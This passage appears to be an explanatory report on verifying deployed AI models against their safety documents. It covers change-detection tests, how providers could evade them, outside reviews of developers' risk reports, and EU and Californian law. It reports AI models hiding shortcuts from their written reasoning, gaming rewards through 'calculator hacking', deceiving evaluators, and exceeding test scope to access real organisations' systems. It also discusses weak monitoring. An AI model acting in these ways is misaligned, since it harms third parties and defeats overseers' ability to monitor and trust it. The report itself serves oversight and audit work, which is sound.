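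Frequent monitoring creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year if the tester ran it daily on a system that never changed. The tester could set a stricter threshold or wait for a difference to last several days, but both make the test slower or less sensitive.

The calculation also assumes that every query is drawn independently from the same pool of requests. A tester who asks 100 questions ten times each also has 1,000 answers, but learns less from them about how the system treats other requests. However, asking each question only once can miss variation in the answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much an answer varies. For between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts, the models refused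 under some combinations and complied under others.

Differences in grading can also make a system appear to have changed. Testers often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, using the same judge model throughout. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. If an outsider measures a rate of 30 per cent where a card reports 15, the gap may therefore come entirely from the grading.

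Keeping the questions, settings and grader fixed removes much of this uncertainty when a tester compares a system's current results with its earlier ones. Comparing them with the results in a system card also requires the developer to have published those details.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares the full text of two sets of answers, whereas counting refusals ignores most of what a model writes. The test needs no answer key or judge, so customers can run it on any task they care about.

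In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts that each asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of two sources, about 250 answers from each. Every answer was up to 50 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. The test then has three steps:

1. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
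2. It calculates the distance between the sources by adding the average similarity within each source and subtracting twice the average similarity between them.
3. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for either source, while two answers from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

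Gao and colleagues set their test's false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a hidden statistical pattern). It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits per number. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It could do this even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because the training had slightly changed the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

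The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. All served versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed if at least half the repeats found a difference, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

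On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. But a failure does not establish that a provider swapped the model, because the provider may have quantized the weights or applied a setting such as temperature incorrectly. Nor does it establish that the answers were worse. On a programming test, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company had no part in the work.

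### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

Repeating such tests every hour on hundreds of endpoints would be expensive. One project that monitored just five APIs with a standard set of benchmarks stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Researchers have since found that they can detect most changes from a single token.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the highest of these values. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together. The researchers therefore averaged ten requests from each period and used a shuffling test like Gao and colleagues'.

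They tested this method on five downloadable models and 290 altered versions of them, many with very small changes. The table compares it with two alternatives. The detection score is the probability that a test reacts more strongly to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
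| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's price. Chauvin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and they filled the benchmark with small changes because they wanted a sensitive detector. The gap between the methods may matter less to a customer who cares only about large changes. At the time, only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

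The low cost let them monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. The rate of change varied by provider. They detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes, or about 0.8.

A second method works without log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the reply switches between them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

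The tester finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. The tester then records 50 replies to each border input as a reference and later sends each input a few more times to check for changes. The simplest rule would raise an alarm if one of the tied tokens failed to appear. With one border input and three new replies, this rule would cause too many false alarms, because an unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 1 in 4 chance of producing the same token three times. With ten replies, the chance falls to about 1 in 500. The researchers instead used five border inputs with three replies each and measured the average difference from the reference.

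This method had a detection score of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year at the same prices. The best other method that also used only the text of the replies cost $67 a year and scored 0.88.

In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the replies had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed different for at least as long. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, showing that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January 2026. The researchers thought that two changes in DeepSeek V3 at other hosts might reflect a similar replacement. They had no public explanation for the rest.

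In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for only 78 per cent. They left out the more expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the leading closed models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid reasoning, because the tester could not see the model's first token.

Sensitive detectors also react to changes that may not matter to users. For example, new graphics chips or serving software can slightly alter a model's probabilities without noticeably affecting its answers. After an alarm, the tester still has to repeat the safety tests to learn whether the system has become more dangerous, safer or neither. Users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days, without such a detector, but a small decline in how a model handles rare requests could go unnoticed for much longer.

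### Detecting a change or verifying a model

What a tester can prove depends mainly on what there is to compare the service with.

| System being tested | Available comparison | What a clear difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| A host's copy of a model with open weights | The tester's own copy of the weights | The host's service differs from the published model |
| A reseller's copy of a closed model | The developer's own API | The reseller's service differs from the developer's |
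| A developer's closed model over time | Earlier answers from the same API | Something changed |
| A developer's closed model and its card | The scores in the card | Little, unless the tester can repeat the same tests |

Open weights give outsiders a fixed reference for checking hosted versions of a model. They can download Meta's files, run them and compare the answers with those from a hosting service, as Gao and colleagues did. If the system card describes those exact files, outsiders can also repeat the developer's tests on them.

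The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders have no copy of their own. They can save the model's answers on release day and compare later answers with them, but the released model may already differ from the version the card describes. This was the problem with o1, because OpenAI had run some of its safety tests on an earlier checkpoint that outsiders could not query.

Resellers of closed models are easier to check, because the developer's API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a cheaper test, with reference fingerprints for 16 models, including versions of Claude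 and GPT. Such tests can expose a dishonest reseller, but they treat the developer's API as correct, so they can't show whether that API matches the system card.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the promised model, since the test covers only the sampled answers. A determined provider could also try to defeat the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to do this:

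- **Mixing models.** A provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model. When a quantized model supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test that compares whole answers detected it no more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.
- **Recognising tests.** If the provider can identify benchmark questions, it can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.
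- **Changing the stated identity.** Some testers simply ask a model what it is. A system prompt telling it to give another name was usually enough to mislead them.
- **Withholding data.** A provider can stop returning log probabilities, which give testers the strongest signal. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025.

Quantization was hard to detect even when no one tried to hide it. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when they had to tell an original from its quantized version, and were right only about half the time. For the smaller models, comparing whole answers caught quantization less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher median, but it also covered watermarks and coarser quantization. Testers also could not require identical text, because across 100 questions the output of commercial services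 never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies of the same models, even with random sampling turned off. Differences in hardware and software were probably the cause.

The model names that providers return with each answer are useful evidence of which version ran, but not proof. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safety checks for AI agents, requested the alias deepseek-chat 1,638 times, and every response named deepseek-v4-flash as the model that had answered. Recording that name helps later researchers identify which version produced the results. The study's older data had no version recorded, and the newer verdicts differed from the older ones in 127 of 819 cases. But the wording of the prompts had also changed. In a separate comparison with the same model, hiding a description from the prompt changed 101 verdicts, so a change of version may explain only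 part of the 127 differences.

Two services can also report the same model name and behave differently. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared two routes to Google's Gemini that reported an identical version string and found that they refused requests at different rates. About one in ten refusals from one route cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's prompt. The tester could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or the service had added it. This single comparison shows that such differences can occur, but not how common they are. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* also found large differences between providers offering nominally the same model.

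Researchers who use hosted models may be unable to reproduce a result once the provider changes the model. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that authors submit a small set of repeatable checks with any paper that relies heavily on a hosted service. Readers could later run the checks to see whether the service still behaves as it did during the research.

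Outsiders could set aside the question of identity and run their own safety tests on the live system. This works well for behaviour that ordinary users encounter, such as refusals or flattery, and the results apply directly to what those users get. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because a filter may block the answers that would reveal them, whereas a developer can test the model without its filters. The results can also become outdated. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, uses a mathematical proof and experiments to argue that tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that it will remain safe after an update.

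Stronger verification needs the provider's cooperation. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software and weights inside it. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. Protection reduced total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 per cent with a single request. If the developer published a code identifying the weights it had tested, users could compare it with the attestation to confirm that the same weights were answering them.

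Attestation could let outsiders confirm that the weights now in use are the ones a developer tested, which they cannot do with queries alone. It would cover only part of a system card because it applies only to components inside the protected area, so a filter or router elsewhere could change undetected. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Contracts that restrict testing

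Some of these tests may also break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which did well on the scorecard, explicitly bans using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could apply to some benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

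The broader clauses do not necessarily prevent independent research. A university group measuring refusal rates is not building a rival product, and researchers regularly publish tests of these companies' models. Abraham and Bucknall counted a developer as restrictive if its terms could reasonably deter outside testing, even if it had never enforced them that way. Their one example of enforcement involved a direct competitor. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among its concerns.

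Still, the uncertainty puts independent testers at a disadvantage. A provider can close an account at any time, which would end a monitoring project that depends on repeating the same queries for months. Researchers with small budgets may also avoid work that could lead to a legal dispute.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, alongside rules on when developers must disclose changes. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Notifying the provider after collecting the data would protect the results better, because a provider that knew about a test in advance could send the tester's requests to a better model, as in the evasion methods that Cai and colleagues studied.

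## 2025 to 2026: what people with inside access have found

Outsiders who query an AI model can tell that its answers have changed, but they usually can't tell whether its safety documents were originally accurate without access to the developer's records. In 2025 and 2026, developers let outside evaluators read unpublished evidence and test models before release. Developers also disclosed mistakes of their own that outsiders couldn't have found.

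### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which argue that its models, including unreleased ones, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight claims. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations.

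Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". The only non-public material they read was Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could compare it with the public version but could not check either against the models or the monitoring records. METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, its internal review and written answers to questions, and let METR interview staff.

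The 2026 reviewers' best guess was that the overall risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about a more capable model, even one that Anthropic trains and monitors in the same way.

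The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This monitoring includes automated checks of what models have already done and classifiers that can block some actions. The public report explained how the system was supposed to work without including the examples that had made METR doubt it.

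The public report was incomplete on this point rather than false. METR complained that the public evidence made the monitoring look better than the full evidence did. Boeing's stabilizer assessment, by contrast, gave a limit that was wrong for the certified aircraft. Both sides had read the same internal argument about misalignment, so their dispute over whether the report can rule it out is a difference of judgement.

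Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it let METR publish the criticism in full. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not alter METR's conclusions. Anthropic has since announced that independent evaluators will get more access than these reviewers had.

### What the public versions left out

Another part of the August report shows how a public statement can be accurate and still omit something important. Anthropic publicly described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main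 indicators.

That is only 1.5 per cent below 2, a negligible difference for such an uncertain estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does.

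For this work METR had the private report and extensive other data, but it could publish little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

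Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it. That requires a lot of trust, because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the report had not adequately supported this claim. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had based its judgement of the models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

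A review can also become outdated if the developer revises the document. METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer. In the February version, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public text (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). When METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March, the public report did not yet match the March version. METR expected Anthropic to update it and promised a new review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinions. METR dated each version, so readers can see which text it assessed. AI developers' safety reports rarely identify the tested version of a model this clearly.

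More access may not settle these disagreements. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An engineer can check whether a limit is 0.6 or 2.5 degrees, but an evaluator who sees all of Anthropic's evidence may still disagree with the company about whether hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Cotra's objection is weaker for factual claims, such as which version a developer tested or whether a filter was on, because an auditor with access to the records could check those now.

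### Training and safeguards that differed from the plan

Google disclosed a training error of this more checkable kind in October 2026. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

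The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the open mentions would have concluded that its behaviour had improved. The penalty made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what it did, because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by leaving the shortcut out.

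Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A document that described only this policy would have been wrong about that run. An outsider querying the finished model might have noticed that its reasoning did not match its actions, but could not have learned that a misplaced penalty was the cause. To describe such training accurately, a developer has to check its records of what ran as well as its plan.

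Anthropic has reported similar problems. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the company disclosed that its grading had put pressure on models' written reasoning and that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. It also disclosed an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

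The same report revealed that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months during conversations between its models and contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Outsiders who tested the classifiers in the public chatbot would not have discovered that they were off for contractors. A description of a safeguard is therefore more useful if it lists where the safeguard does not run.

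These cases can't show how common such errors are, because they include only errors that the developers noticed and chose to report. Another incident suggests that preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

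Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave the corrected total on 9 September, 41 days after the first announcement. By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude to look for its own misconduct has an obvious weakness, though the wider search did find all the known cases again.

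### Which versions outside testers receive

Evaluators who test a model before release often get a different version from the one customers will use. OpenAI's outside red-teamers tested a near-final checkpoint of o1. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour Apollo found to a fault it corrected in later training. Apollo's warning was useful to Anthropic because it came early, but that also meant its results did not describe the released model.

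The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in general-release models such as Fable 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August 2026 and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

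Nine out of 43 is about 21 per cent, but customers would not see such behaviour at that rate, because they would use the model with safeguards on and would mostly ask for other things. Testers remove the safeguards to see what a model can do, but somebody also has to test it with the safeguards on to find out how well the product protects people.

METR's test of Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026 was limited in another way. METR (2026) used the model through an API and received a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had completed, so the tasks were not hard enough to provide that bound. METR concluded from these results and Anthropic's information that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.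 It also found that Mythos 5 generally did better than Claude Mythos Preview, but it used an early checkpoint of Preview, so the comparison doesn't show how much Mythos 5 improved on the finished version.

Access before release also misses risks from models that a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in their own work. It covers 16 February to 16 March, and giving these dates avoids implying that the findings apply to agents the companies used later. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

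If developers share an early version of a model, testers have more time and the developers can still fix what they find, but the model will change before release. If developers wait for the final version, the results apply to the product, but a serious finding would delay the release. Testers could examine an early version thoroughly, then repeat the tests that gave the most worrying results on the final one. The published results would need to identify both versions.

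### Predicting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI has tried a more direct way to connect tests with what users experience. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
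2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the predictions.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The main trial tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

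Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. If the prediction was 10 cases per 100,000 answers, a fivefold error would mean a real rate of 2 or 50. The table compares the method with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's tests on difficult requests, whose scores appear in its system cards, and the other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

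| What the researchers compared | Alternative | Result for the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rate would rise or fall, for disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half | Difficult requests | Right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4's rates of disallowed content | Difficult requests | Closer in 6 of 9 categories |
| GPT-5.4's rates of all tracked misbehaviour | No change | Closer in 11 of 20 categories |
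| The same, for rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 | No change | Closer in 8 of 11 categories |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates significantly better than assuming no change from its predecessor, because many of the rates were close to the predecessor's. This gives some support to developers who carry old results over to a similar model. But the simulation did better on the rates that changed, and developers can't know beforehand which ones will.

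The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training rewards that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

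Because the grader stays the same, a developer could use this method to tell when a card's figures are no longer accurate. Suppose a card predicts 10 cases per 100,000 answers. In the first month, the developer checks 200,000 real answers and finds 24 cases, or 12 per 100,000. Six months later, another 200,000 answers contain 80 cases, or 40 per 100,000.

The later rate is four times the prediction, which is within the method's usual error, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence. The rise from 24 to 80 cases is much stronger evidence, because it compares two measurements of real use and is far too large to be chance. The card would need a new figure whatever caused the rise, but the developer could look for the cause by running the original snapshot on the recent conversations. If it produced about 12 cases per 100,000, the deployed system had probably changed, whereas about 40 would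 mean that users were probably asking for different things.

The figures would still cover only part of what people do with a model. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also simulated only one answer at a time, so the method could miss problems that build up over a long conversation. A fixed list of categories can also miss new problems, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is meant to reduce this risk. When the researchers later applied it to GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

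Only the developer has its users' conversations, but outsiders could do a rougher version of the check. Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and its predictions were less accurate but still informative. They propose that developers publish their predictions in system cards, along with the rates they measure after release. If a developer also published the grader's instructions, an outside evaluator could run the same measurement on the live model through its API.

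## 2024 to 2026: what the law requires when an AI system changes

METR could read Anthropic's private risk report only because Anthropic let it. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some of this cooperation. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and test its model, and California's attorney general can sue over misleading safety statements. But none of these laws requires an official to confirm, before release, that a system card describes the product. They also mostly let developers decide when a change is large enough to need a new document.

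### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested a model, and to keep the documentation up to date. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

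Neither article specifies how much a model must change before the provider has to test it again. Abraham and Bucknall found this weakness across AI governance frameworks, which refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, before putting a model on the market, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the developer is making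 such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change in the EU. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The test under this rule is whether the old safety argument still holds. The company that makes the change is the first to apply that test, as under the US aviation act of 2020.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

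Commission guidelines give one numerical threshold, but for a different purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this kind of threshold mainly suits further training and misses many changes to the deployed system. A new filter or system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the answers.

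Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model through its API or by other means, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the act delayed fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but did not propose changing the date when fines begin for providers of general-purpose models.

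### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also assess the model for catastrophic risks and summarise the results in the report. An updated system card can serve as this report.

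Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The framework also has to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same requirement in New York's law. Each large developer therefore writes its own definition of a substantial modification. The law then holds the developer to that definition, although a vague one is hard to violate.

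According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general make rules about key definitions. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change those definitions.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

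An inaccurate system card would not always break this rule. If a developer today used risk ratings from an earlier checkpoint without saying so, as OpenAI did when it released o1, the attorney general could argue that the card was misleading about catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that the versions differed too little to matter. The attorney general would have a much weaker case over Meta's high LMArena score for a version of Llama 4 that people could not download, because the score measures which answers people prefer, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

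The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). SB 53 does not set up routine inspections in which officials compare a report with the model it describes.

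*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting government bodies verify the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, the paper concluded that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Without a stronger system, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, incidents and outside critics to learn that a published statement is wrong.

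### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known allegation under SB 53 weeks after the law took effect. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* but did not report a formal complaint to the state. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

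GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special protection at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needed this protection only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording's meaning in the model's system card.

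OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous.

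The case depends on what the framework meant and what the model could do. Anyone can compare the framework's text with the card, but outsiders have much less evidence about the model's capabilities. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 would require the company to publish the modified version and its reasons for the change, but no new version was necessary if the clarification only explained what the text already meant.

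States can also challenge safety claims under older laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to PPC Land (2026), the state's grounds include consumer-protection law, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit concerns how OpenAI marketed and released ChatGPT, not whether a system card matched a particular version.

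### New York's RAISE Act

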